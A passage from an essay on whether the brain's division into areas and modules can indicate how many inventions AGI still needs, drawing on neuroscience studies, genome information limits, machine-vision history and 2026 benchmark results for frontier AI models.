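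Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, applied Tooby and Cosmides's ideas to AI. He wrote that intelligence depends on many interdependent subsystems, and blamed the field's failures on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind the mind. He compared these subsystems to the heart, since an animal without one stops functioning altogether rather than becoming slightly worse at catching prey. He also borrowed Tooby and Cosmides's claim that evolution has "no privileged tendency" to build in simple, general principles.

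Yudkowsky's essay gives no total number of inventions. It mentions 52 areas in each hemisphere of the cortex (Brodmann's numbering) to show how complicated the brain is, and it describes five levels of organisation: code, sensory modalities (such as vision), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Neither number is a count of inventions. Yudkowsky also gives an example of one mechanism with more than one use. Brain-damage studies suggest that the tissue for recognising faces also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise.

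If Yudkowsky is right, the number of subsystems matters less than how much they depend on one another. In his simplified example of an eye, each of five parts, including the lens and the retina, depends on a separate gene that 20% of a population carries. The chance of having all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Evolution gets around this by adding one useful feature at a time, each building on features that are already common. AI researchers can plan several parts together, but if no part does anything useful alone, they can't tell which parts they have right until all of them work, just as Simon's thief can't tell which dials are right when the safe gives no clicks.

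| Account | Number | What it counts | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountcastle, Hawkins | 1 | Basic circuits in the cortex | Inferred |
| Cannell | 1 or about 6 | Learning procedures, or main subsystems | Six subsystems is Cannell's own count |
| Doya | 3 | Kinds of learning | Doya's own count |
| Byrnes | 2 or about 3 | Subsystems, or learning algorithms | Two is Byrnes's own count; three is inferred |
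| Marcus and colleagues | Dozens | Basic computations in the cortex | Inferred |
| Tooby and Cosmides | Hundreds or thousands | Evolved modules | Their own count |
| Yudkowsky | Many | Subsystems that need one another | No total |

### What happens when cortex gets the wrong input

If each area of the cortex has its own inborn algorithm, it should process another area's input poorly. Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested this in ferrets, whose visual pathways are still growing at birth. They cut off the normal input to the auditory part of the thalamus in newborns. Fibres from the eye then grew into that part, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

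Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported in 2000 that cells in this rewired auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The cells were about as selective as normal visual cells, and those that preferred similar angles were grouped together. But the layout was less orderly than in the visual cortex, and the long-range connections were between those of normal auditory and visual cortex in form.

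In a companion study, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether the animals could use these signals to see. They rewired one hemisphere, trained the ferrets to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds, and then showed lights in a part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served. The ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights. They could also tell striped patterns apart, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

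Studies of blind people also suggest that the visual cortex can process other senses. Leonardo Cohen and colleagues reported in 1997 that magnetic pulses over the visual cortex made people who had been blind from an early age misread Braille and raised letters. The same pulses had no effect on sighted people's sense of touch. In 2011 Lore Thaler, Stephen Arnott and Melvyn Goodale scanned two blind men who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. The men listened to recordings of clicks with and without the echoes. The echoes increased activity in the visual cortex but not in the auditory cortex.

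Cannell considers the evidence from ferrets and blind people decisive against inborn, task-specific circuits in the cortex. Defenders of modules have several replies. Steven Pinker argued in *The Blank Slate* (2002) that sight and hearing pose similar problems, so the auditory cortex may have been suited to some visual work all along. The ferrets' rewired cortex also processed vision less well than normal visual cortex does. This could mean that visual cortex has useful features that auditory cortex lacks, although Cannell suggests that crude surgery might be the cause. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that studies of this kind reveal abilities an area already had, and that claims of wholesale reorganisation are exaggerated.

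Reading is a useful test of these replies. Lior Reich and colleagues found in 2011 that reading Braille activates nearly the same spot in people blind from birth as reading print does in sighted people. This suggests that the spot is specialized for a particular job, whichever sense supplies the information. But writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a module for it. The spot more likely learns to read because it has suitable connections, for example to language areas.

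The commenter who criticised Cannell's essay also pointed out that damage to particular brain regions causes particular losses, such as an inability to recognise faces. Cannell replied that we should expect this on either view, since damage to the tissue that stores a learned skill also destroys the skill.

Together, the experiments make it unlikely that each of Glasser's 180 areas runs its own inborn algorithm. But they don't show that the cortex uses only one algorithm, because every area could contain the same large toolkit. If the auditory cortex has all the basic computations that Marcus and colleagues have in mind, it can use the visual ones when it receives visual signals. Reproducing a uniform cortex would then still require dozens of inventions.

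### Differences between areas, and circuits below the cortex

Areas of the cortex differ before experience can shape them. In 1999 Emily Miyashita-Lin and colleagues studied mutant mice in which fibres from the thalamus never reach the cortex. At birth, different regions of the cortex still had their usual patterns of gene activity. Yet region-specific structure also depends on input. In 1991 Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary moved pieces of embryonic visual cortex into the touch area of newborn rats, and the transplants developed barrels, the clusters of cells that normally represent individual whiskers.

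Adult areas also differ in structure. The input layer is thick in the primary visual area but barely visible in the motor cortex, and cells towards the front of the brain have many more contact points for incoming signals than cells in the primary visual area. Byrnes compares such differences to the settings and wiring of one algorithm, and Chen and Macosko interpret the variation in cell types similarly. Someone who favours a toolkit can read the same differences as signs of different computations. To settle this, neuroscientists would need to understand a patch of cortex's computation well enough to reproduce it, then change only the settings and see whether it could do another patch's job.

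The clearest cases of inborn programs lie below the cortex. Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse brainstem that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Within an hour of birth, babies turn further to follow a moving face-like pattern than a scrambled one, and many researchers attribute this to structures below the cortex. In the 1990s Jaak Panksepp and colleagues found that removing rats' cortex soon after birth doesn't stop them from play-fighting when young.

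Byrnes acknowledges that studies of newborns are hard to interpret. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn. Researchers still dispute whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since flashing lights and music can also make them stick out their tongues.

So the case for many inborn modules is strong for behaviour that an animal needs early in life, but weak for abilities that people acquire through long experience, such as reading and mathematics. A forecast of AGI depends mostly on these acquired abilities. Inborn circuits would raise the number of components only if general learning depends on them. For example, a child might need an inborn attraction to faces and voices to learn language.

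### How many algorithms fit in the genome?

The genome limits how much information evolution can have built into the brain. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds, so it carries at most 2 bits:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits = 775 megabytes

A person's two copies of the genome are nearly identical, so the second adds little information. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that natural selection preserves only about 8% of human DNA, which would leave about 62 megabytes of useful information for the entire body.

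The genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain in advance. Byrnes notes that the cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, small neurons that combine incoming signals. Even one bit for each would take 6.25 gigabytes, eight times the maximum for the whole genome. The genome must therefore contain general rules for growing and adjusting connections, like a recipe in Simon's sense.

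The number of rules is much harder to limit. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the maximum, or 7.75 megabytes, specifies the brain's algorithms. If k is the number of algorithms and s is the average size of each, then k × s can't exceed 7.75 megabytes:

| Average size of an algorithm | Largest number that fits |
|---|---|
| 1 megabyte | About 8 |
| 10 kilobytes | 775 |
| 1 kilobyte | 7,750 |
| 155 bytes | 50,000 |

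The same 7.75 megabytes could hold either Cannell's six subsystems, at over a megabyte each, or Tooby and Cosmides's thousands of modules, at a kilobyte or two each. Nobody knows how large the brain's algorithms are. Many of them could also share code, as computer programs share a library, in which case even more would fit.

Cannell argues that limited space favours general learning, since every extra instruction uses some of it and evolution finds short solutions more easily than long ones. He concedes that these effects are hard to quantify. But any algorithm that was useful often enough would also give organisms a large advantage if it were built in, and the genome would have room for many short ones.

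Some people argue that the brain's design must be easy to discover because the genome is small. One objection is that DNA doesn't build a brain alone, since it relies on the chemistry of the cell and the womb. The usual answer is that the genome also specifies most of that machinery, so the machinery adds little design information. A stronger objection is that evolution may have compressed the design. Compressed code has little repetition, and one short stretch can affect many things, so a few kilobytes could contain many separate ideas. Short descriptions can also take a long time to find. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism fit on a few lines, but physicists needed decades of experiments and several distinct ideas to find them.

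## Why the brain's division may guide research only at the project level

Maps of the brain and theories of the cortex don't lead to an agreed number of components. The brain may still show which large jobs a mind has to do, such as seeing, using language and remembering, without showing how many inventions each job takes or where one invention ends and the next begins. If so, the brain's division can help people plan research at the project level, but it can't tell a forecaster how many ideas are missing.

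Suppose the brain suggests J large jobs, and job i takes nᵢ inventions. The total number of inventions is then

N = n₁ + n₂ + … + n_J − s + g

where s removes the double counting of inventions that serve several jobs, and g is the number of extra inventions that make the jobs work together. With six jobs that take between one and five inventions each, the sum is anywhere from 6 to 30 before either correction. The argument says that the brain is a fair guide to J and a poor guide to everything else in the formula.

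Someone who disagrees has to show that finer divisions of the brain correspond to separate mechanisms. ChrisHallquist (2012), in *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, thinks it likely that each region has its own small-scale wiring to support its function, and that this wiring is quite complex in some regions. If so, a more detailed map would bring us closer to the number of independent components general intelligence needs.

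AI research already follows the coarse division. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Ott, 2019) describes how researchers pick a human ability and make it a separate field, such as computer vision for seeing and natural language processing for talking. The coarse division can also help estimate hardware needs. *10 quick takes about AGI* proposes taking the large tasks that AI already does about as well as people, such as vision and speech, and finding what fraction of the brain's neurons and energy goes to them.

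Below the project level, matching abilities to inventions soon becomes misleading. Ott lists several reinforcement learning methods that each correspond to something people can do. Learning from past experience corresponds to experience replay, in which a system stores its experiences and trains on them again. Learning from mistakes corresponds to hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever the system did achieve. Learning from larger mistakes corresponds to prioritised experience replay, which picks the more surprising experiences more often. These three abilities don't correspond to three independent inventions, because the last two methods modify experience replay and are much easier to invent once it exists.

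### Parts and jobs match many to many

Much of the evidence that different parts of the brain do different jobs comes from people with brain damage. If damage to one place impairs one task and spares another, the impaired task may simply be harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to place A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to place B does the reverse. A difference in difficulty can't explain both results.

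Memory is a classic example. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could still repeat a string of digits, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. In 1969 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described patient K.F., whose left cortex was damaged. He could reliably repeat only one or two digits, yet his long-term learning was normal. Holding words in mind for a few seconds and remembering them for years must therefore depend on at least partly different tissue.

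But a double dissociation does not always reveal a module for each task. David Plaut showed this in 1995 with a neural network that had learned to work out words' meanings from their spellings. The network had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words. Yet it made more mistakes on abstract words when he damaged one set of connections, and more on concrete words when he severely damaged another. The first set produced an initial guess at the meaning, and the second cleaned up that guess. Both kinds of word needed both sets, but concrete words relied more on the second because they had more features of meaning. Someone who saw only the mistakes might have concluded that the network had a module for each kind of word.

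One region can also contribute to many tasks. In 2010 Michael Anderson reviewed 1,469 brain-scanning experiments from eleven areas of psychology, including vision, language and reasoning. A typical large region of cortex was active in tasks from nine of the eleven areas. When he divided the cortex into almost a thousand small regions, each was still active in tasks from about four areas on average. Anderson's explanation, which he calls neural reuse, is that evolution and development build new abilities by combining existing regions in new ways. In support, he found that language, which evolved late, uses more widely scattered regions than vision does.

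Anderson distinguishes the operation a region performs from the tasks that use it. Broca's area, towards the front of the left hemisphere, is known for its role in speech, but it is also active when people plan movements or listen to music. If it performs one operation in all three cases, such as putting elements in order, counting its tasks would overstate the number of inventions needed. Nobody has a reliable way to infer the operation from the tasks.

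Averaging brain scans over many people can exaggerate reuse, because it blurs neighbouring regions together. Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher avoided this in 2011 by locating the language regions in each person separately. Most of those regions responded strongly to sentences and hardly at all to arithmetic or music. So language has its own tissue, and Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* reports that most neuroscientists accept at least some specialisation. But when Fedorenko and colleagues looked in 2020 for a place within these regions that handles grammar but not word meanings, they didn't find one. The clear division in this case is at the project level, between language and abilities such as arithmetic and music.

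Even perfect access to the tissue might not reveal the finer divisions. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer processor that engineers understand completely. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall), then disabled the transistors one at a time. Some were essential to one game but unnecessary for the other two. Each of these performs a tiny step, such as part of an addition, that only one of the games happened to need, but by the logic of a lesion study, one needed only for Donkey Kong would be the Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the screen, though no transistor has the job of representing brightness.

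The comparison is limited because the games are software that the processor loads, whereas much of what a brain region does is built into its own connections. Neurologists also usually study damage to large areas rather than single cells. The processor has real parts, such as an arithmetic unit and registers that hold numbers, and a researcher who disabled a whole unit at a time would be more likely to find them. This is another reason to trust coarse divisions more than fine ones.

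### One learning rule can produce many regions

Learned specialisation can produce many regions from few mechanisms. One likely reason it occurs is that tasks interfere with each other. When two tasks use the same unit of a network, each may require different changes to that unit's connections, so the network makes fewer errors if some units serve mainly one task and some mainly the other. Training produces this division because it keeps any change that reduces error.

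Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 when they trained a single network of 256 units on 20 tasks that psychologists and neuroscientists use, such as comparing two stimuli or remembering a direction until a signal to respond. All the units began alike apart from their random connections. After training, they fell into clusters that were active in different groups of tasks, and switching off one cluster damaged some tasks much more than others. How clearly the clusters formed depended on the mathematical function that turned each unit's input into its output. The researchers used one learning procedure throughout and did not design any of the clusters, so counting the clusters would not show how many separate inventions the network needed.

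Katharina Dobs and colleagues did something similar for vision in 2022. People have a patch of cortex that responds more to faces than to other objects, and many neuroscientists regard it as one of the best examples of a specialised region. Dobs and colleagues trained one network to recognise faces, another to recognise objects, and a third to do both. The features each single-task network learned were of little use for the other task, but the network trained on both performed about as well as the two separate ones. When the team removed the units in its later layers that mattered most for faces, face recognition suffered much more than object recognition. Removing the units that mattered most for objects had the opposite effect. The network had divided into one part for faces and another for objects, and the same thing happened to varying degrees with other categories.

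These networks are artificial, so they show that training can produce a face region, but not whether it does so in the brain. Some evidence from animals suggests that it does. Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported in 2017 that macaques raised without ever seeing a face did not develop the usual face regions, though they did develop regions that respond to hands. But N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found in 2020 that when people blind from birth explore faces by touch, their brains respond in the usual place. Inborn connections may therefore determine where a face region forms, while experience makes it specialise in faces.

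Language models also have specialised parts. Neuroscientists find the language regions in a person's brain by comparing its responses to sentences with its responses to strings of nonsense words. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this test to 18 language models and found units in each that responded selectively to sentences. Switching off a small number of these units badly damaged the model's language, while switching off the same number of random units did not. The team also used tests from neuroscience to look for units specialised for reasoning and for understanding other people, and found them in only some of the models. Models built from similar ideas can thus end up with different divisions, so an outsider who counted the parts of two such models could get different numbers even though both were built from nearly the same inventions.

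The number of learned parts can also exceed the number of distinct jobs. Salatiello describes experiments in which researchers switched off the connections in a trained network that one step of a task did not need, leaving the part that carries out that step. The networks did not reuse that part when the same step came up in a different combination of steps, so they had learned the same rule more than once.

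Even when a designer chooses the number of parts in a system, that number has little to do with how many inventions the system required. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. This lets engineers enlarge a model without a proportional increase in the computation needed for each piece of text. Salatiello reports that an early version in 2017 increased capacity a thousandfold with modest extra computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 256 routed experts in most of its layers, and Kimi K2, from July 2025, has 384. Both models use the same idea, and the 128 additional experts did not each require a new invention.

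### Wiring, energy and ancestry

Evolution had reasons to divide the brain that an engineer may not share. The most basic is the cost of wiring. If each of N nerve cells connects to all the others, the brain needs about N² connections. If the cells form m separate areas, with full connections only inside each area, the number falls to

m × (N/m)² = N²/m

For 1,000 cells, this is a million connections without areas and 100,000 with ten areas, plus the connections between areas. The saving matters more as a brain grows, because the number of possible connections rises with the square of the number of cells. James Ringo argued in 1991 that larger brains should be more specialised for this reason. A species could therefore gain areas as its brain grows, without any new mechanism.

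Simulated evolution supports the link between wiring and modules. In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved small networks to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "eye". When selection depended only on performance, few networks were modular. When selection also favoured networks with fewer connections, modules appeared, often one for each half of the eye. Salatiello describes another route to modularity, from earlier simulations by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon. In these, the overall goal kept changing but its sub-goals stayed the same, and modular networks evolved because they could adapt quickly by recombining parts that already worked.

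Engineers face different limits than evolution did. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which comes to 3.15 megawatt-hours over 18 years. Salatiello cites an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, or about 400 times as much. Since developers can pay for that much energy, they can often keep one large network where evolution might have needed several small ones. The difference is one of degree, because computation still costs money and developers use mixture-of-experts models to reduce it. But the divisions that make a model cheaper to run need not match those that save energy in the brain.

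The brain has other divisions that it inherited from its ancestors and that an engineer would have no reason to copy. In fish and frogs, the main visual centre is a structure in the midbrain. Mammals still have this structure, and it helps to direct their eyes, though the cortex has taken over most of their vision. We have two visual systems partly because evolution modifies what is already there and rarely starts again. A different arrangement can also work, since crows and parrots lack the six-layered cortex of mammals but solve problems that defeat most mammals.

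At the finest scale, cells have so many effects that it can be hard to say which ones matter. Byrnes's *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* suggests that a neuron may have one main function that people can understand and dozens of side effects that evolution has occasionally put to use. Simple components can also produce patterns that can be explained only by running a simulation and seeing them appear. A complicated piece of brain may therefore implement a simple idea, and studying it in more detail will not necessarily bring researchers closer to that idea.

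### Features that belong to no single part

Thórisson and Nivel (2009) argue in *Holistic Intelligence* that some features of a mind affect almost everything it does, so no list of separate parts will include them. They call these features transversal and give attention, learning and a sense of time as examples. Planning, moving and understanding all require a mind to decide what to attend to, learn from the result and keep track of how long things take.

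Thórisson and Nivel give the example of a household robot with separate skills for washing dishes, doing laundry, cooking and playing with the cat. The robot could have all these skills and still be dangerous. If the cat jumps into the washing machine while the robot is doing something else, the robot has to notice, understand what this means, judge how quickly it must act, and switch tasks. None of the separate skills includes this ability. Thórisson and Nivel doubted that anyone could add it afterwards with "superglue software", and predicted that projects that assembled hand-made modules would stall as integrating them became overwhelming.

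In the formula, transversal features belong to g, the inventions that no single job requires. They are also hard to count in the brain. For example, the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, is only a speck on a brain map, but it sends noradrenaline to nearly the whole cortex and so affects alertness and learning almost everywhere.

Events since 2009 support the diagnosis better than the prediction of delay. One training procedure adjusts an entire language model, as Thórisson and Nivel wanted, instead of people assembling it from hand-made modules. Every layer of a standard transformer includes attention, but this only selects relevant pieces of the input, whereas a robot also has to choose between tasks. So system-wide features may increase the number of components needed, as a sense of time would if the system lacked one, or reduce it, as when one learning procedure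 replaces a separate method for each skill.

Separating parts cleanly also has a drawback. Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, considers an agent with three parts: a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that ranks those consequences, and a planner that searches for the best action. A designer can replace one part without changing the others. For example, if a delivery robot has a map, a list of destinations and a route finder, the map and route finder still work when a destination changes.

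But searching for a plan at every step takes a lot of computation. A robot can use less by learning a habit, such as turning left at the lift, which combines all three pieces. The habit is fast, but useless when the destination changes. An agent can reduce computation further by learning only the facts that affect its present reward, but then nobody can recover the other facts later. Millidge concludes that complete separation is one end of a trade-off between flexibility and computation, and that both people and deep-learning systems fall somewhere in between.

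This explains why we shouldn't expect clear borders between the parts of a brain or a trained network, but we can infer less from it about how many inventions general intelligence needs. Researchers invented planning methods and methods for learning habits separately, and an agent that blends them still relies on both ideas. In an architecture that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, which Salatiello summarises, the system plans slowly when a task is new, then trains a fast module to imitate the plans. Once the system has practised enough, an observer might see only the fast module at work and miss the planning method it learned from.

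### Thirty-two visual areas and a handful of inventions

Vision is the best place to compare a count of brain parts with a count of inventions, because neuroscientists have mapped the visual system in detail and engineers have made great progress on machine vision. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen compiled what anatomists knew about the macaque's visual cortex. They listed 25 areas that are mainly or entirely visual and seven more that receive a lot of visual input, for a total of 32. They counted 305 connections among these areas, about 31% of the 992 possible.

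Felleman and Van Essen then arranged the visual areas of the cortex into a hierarchy of ten levels by applying a rule to each known connection. The rule is that connections carrying signals forward from the eyes tend to end in the middle layer of the receiving area, while connections carrying signals back avoid that layer. The order is less certain than their diagram suggests. In 1996, Claus Hilgetag and colleagues used a computer to search for alternatives and found more than 150,000 hierarchies with fewer exceptions to the rule than the published one.

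If each visual area took one invention, machine vision would have needed 32. AlexNet, the network that began the modern era, relied on far fewer new ideas. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered it in an image-recognition contest in 2012. It had eight layers of adjustable connections. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer was wrong if the correct category was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet was wrong 15.3% of the time, and the runner-up 26.2%. In 2015 a team at Microsoft reduced the error to 3.6% with residual networks of up to 152 layers. In 2020 a team at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words.

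Later systems have kept that design. DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, is a vision transformer that learned from 1.7 billion images without any labels. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026, uses a vision transformer to turn images into input for a language model. A fair list of the main ideas would be something like this:

| Idea | What it does | A network that uses it |
|---|---|---|
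| Convolution | Applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so a pattern learned in one place is recognisable in all of them | AlexNet |
| Backpropagation | Works out how much each connection contributed to an error, and in which direction to adjust it | All of them |
| Skip connections | Let signals bypass layers, which makes very deep networks trainable | Residual networks |
| Attention between patches | Lets any part of an image affect how the network interprets any other part | Vision transformer |
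| Learning without labels | Gets useful features from images alone, for example by matching two views of the same picture | DINOv3 |

The list leaves out the hardware, the collections of images and many improvements to training. But no item on it corresponds to a visual area. Backpropagation, skip connections and attention also appear in language models, so in the formula they belong partly to s. A team that already has a language model therefore needs even fewer extra ideas for vision.

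The networks develop stages that resemble visual areas without anyone designing them. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared networks trained to recognise objects with recordings from macaques. The top layer of their best network predicted responses well in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual hierarchy. An intermediate layer predicted responses in V4, an earlier stage, better than the top layer did. An anatomist might reasonably mark these layers as separate areas, even though a single training procedure produced both.

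The comparison is somewhat unfair to the brain. The 32 areas also handle motion, depth and guiding the hands, whereas AlexNet only named objects. About ten of them lie on the main path for recognising objects, so ten is a better number to compare with the number of ideas behind AlexNet. Newer networks also do more than name objects. With small additions, DINOv3 can estimate depth and trace the outlines of objects. Robots that have to see in order to act would need more ideas, though probably still fewer than 32, and nobody could have worked out how many from a map of the visual cortex.

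### Complementary learning systems

The best objection is that finer divisions of the brain have already helped AI. Memory is one job at the project level, but James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly divided it in two in their 1995 theory of complementary learning systems. According to the theory, the hippocampus learns quickly, the cortex learns slowly, and a mind needs both kinds of learning.

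The reason comes from a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When a neural network learns something new, it often overwrites what it learned before. McClelland and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had learned facts about plants, birds and fish. When they trained it only on penguins, which are birds but swim and can't fly, it learned quickly, but its knowledge of other animals deteriorated. When they mixed the facts about penguins with the old ones, it learned more slowly and kept what it had learned before.

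On this theory, the hippocampus solves the problem by storing each experience immediately, in a pattern that overlaps little with the others. It then replays these experiences to the cortex over days or years, mixed with other memories, and the cortex gradually adjusts. McNaughton and Matthew Wilson had reported some direct evidence in 1994. Cells in a rat's hippocampus that were active together while the rat explored tended to be active together again when it slept afterwards.

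Replay has been very useful in AI. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind built a system that learned to play 49 Atari video games. It stored its last million frames of experience and trained on random samples from them, partly so that it would not learn only from its most recent experience. In the game Breakout it scored about 317 with replay and about 10 without. Mnih and colleagues themselves connected replay to the hippocampus.

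The theory also points to something AI systems still do badly. Salatiello lists catastrophic forgetting among the limitations of current systems, and GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage is consistent with this. A forecaster who knew only that the brain has "memory" might have considered memory solved when chatbots became able to search documents. Someone who knew the theory would have asked whether the system could also absorb new experience into its general knowledge without damaging what it already knew.

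However, Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay to reinforcement learning in 1992, three years before the theory appeared, because it let a robot make better use of its experience. The brain therefore did not supply replay to engineers in the way this story suggests. McClelland and colleagues drew their argument for two learning systems largely from the behaviour of artificial networks, and used it to explain why the brain has this division. There are also ways to prevent forgetting without replay. Salatiello describes systems that freeze the connections they have already trained and add a new module for each task. These systems cannot forget earlier tasks, but they grow with every new one.

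The count of two memory systems is also less certain than it looks. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues taught rats where to find different flavours of food in an arena. Once the rats knew the general layout, they could learn the location of a new flavour in a single trial, and two days later they could remember it without their hippocampus. So the cortex can learn fast when new facts fit existing knowledge. In 2017 Anna Schapiro and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus itself contains two routes, one for learning single episodes quickly and one for learning regularities more slowly. If they are right, the division between fast and slow learning recurs within the hippocampus, and the number of memory systems again depends on the scale at which we count them.

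### Dopamine, and what finer divisions can offer

The other favourite example is the match between dopamine cells and the error signal in temporal-difference learning. It connects one small group of cells with one term in an equation, which makes it much more specific than anything at the project level. Ott notes that dopamine's purpose is still highly contested, because it also seems to be involved in pleasure and other aspects of thought. But few findings connect a piece of the brain so closely with an algorithm.

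Here too the algorithm came first. Richard Sutton published it in 1988, before Schultz's recordings of the 1990s. A later refinement also preceded the evidence from the brain. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos improved reinforcement learning by having a system predict the whole range of rewards it might receive, not just the average. Three years later, Dabney and colleagues found signs of this in mice. Some dopamine cells responded as if the expected reward were large and others as if it were small, so together they could represent the range. Sutton did take ideas from biology, but mainly from experiments on how animals learn to associate a signal with food, which don't show how many parts the brain has.

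Convolution is a better example in defense of finer divisions. In the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge in one exact position, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a small region. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in 1980 in a network called the neocognitron, the forerunner of later convolutional networks. A detail at the level of cell types therefore inspired the invention, so the claim that the brain can guide research only at the project level is too strong. Researchers looking for ideas have good reason to study the details.

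These cases weaken the argument much less for someone who needs a number of components. Hubel and Wiesel's discovery of two kinds of cell led to one invention, which vision transformers later showed to be largely dispensable. Research on dopamine confirmed an algorithm that engineers already had. The theory of complementary learning systems comes closest to an exception, because its reason for the division applies to machines as well as brains. A network that learns quickly from single events tends to damage what it has already learned. That reason justifies listing continual learning among the things AI lacks, but it doesn't settle whether to count it as one missing component or two (a fast store and a safe way to move its contents into the slow one). Engineers who find a way to train a single network without forgetting may need neither.

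## Estimates that do not start from the brain

Forecasters can also estimate how many components are missing without looking at the brain. Experts list the problems that AI researchers haven't solved. Psychologists list the abilities that tests can measure. Statisticians use the scores of many AI models to work out how few dimensions can describe how the models differ. Their totals run from one to ten or more, largely because the three groups count different things, and none of them counts the inventions that AI still needs.

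### One or two breakthroughs, or six unsolved problems

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives one of the lowest counts. In January 2026 he said AGI may need "one or two more breakthroughs", as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. He named five gaps, though: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, and better long-term memory, reasoning and planning. He also said an AGI would have to come up with important conjectures of its own, which he considers much harder than proving other people's.

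One or two breakthroughs could be enough if each fills several gaps. For example, a system that kept learning after its release would need to store what it learned, so it would have a kind of long-term memory. It would also have to learn from few examples, since most experiences happen only once. In the notation used earlier, c(memory | continual learning) might be close to zero.

Other leading researchers disagree about whether anything is missing. According to *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a collection of their remarks, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman expects AGI to happen based on what he already sees. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's co-founders, doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. John Schulman, another co-founder, said "it's hard to know what we need."

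Kahn reports that Yann LeCun thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they lack a world model that predicts the consequences of actions. The world model is one of six modules in the architecture LeCun proposed in 2022.

People who expect AGI to take a long time tend to give longer lists. A typical one has six unsolved problems:

- **Hierarchical planning:** breaking a task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones. Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen without stepping on the cat.
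- **Continual learning:** learning after training ends.
- **Learning from video:** predicting what happens next in a scene, where there are no ready-made units like words.
- **Data efficiency:** learning from as few examples as people need.
- **Generalisation:** coping with situations unlike those in training.
- **Reliability:** getting things right 99.999% of the time where people do.

These problems overlap too much to count as six components. A system can learn from a few examples only if it generalises well from each, so solving data efficiency would also solve much of generalisation. Reliability may need no invention of its own if it improves along with everything else, but hierarchical planning might need several. Solving all six problems could therefore take as few as three inventions or as many as ten.

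### Which gaps are still open in late 2026

Lists of gaps also go out of date quickly. Generalisation is a good example. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize reported in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In September, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new flagship model scored 62.7%.

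That score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The same model scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input. A large part of the apparent gap in ability therefore depended on the harness.

Reasoning has improved about as fast, at least in mathematics. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

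Planning is harder to judge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. A task that long contains many nested subtasks, so the model can do considerable planning, at least on a computer.

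But succeeding half the time is far from reliable. Help Net Security reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that OpenAI's agents still needed human help with over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

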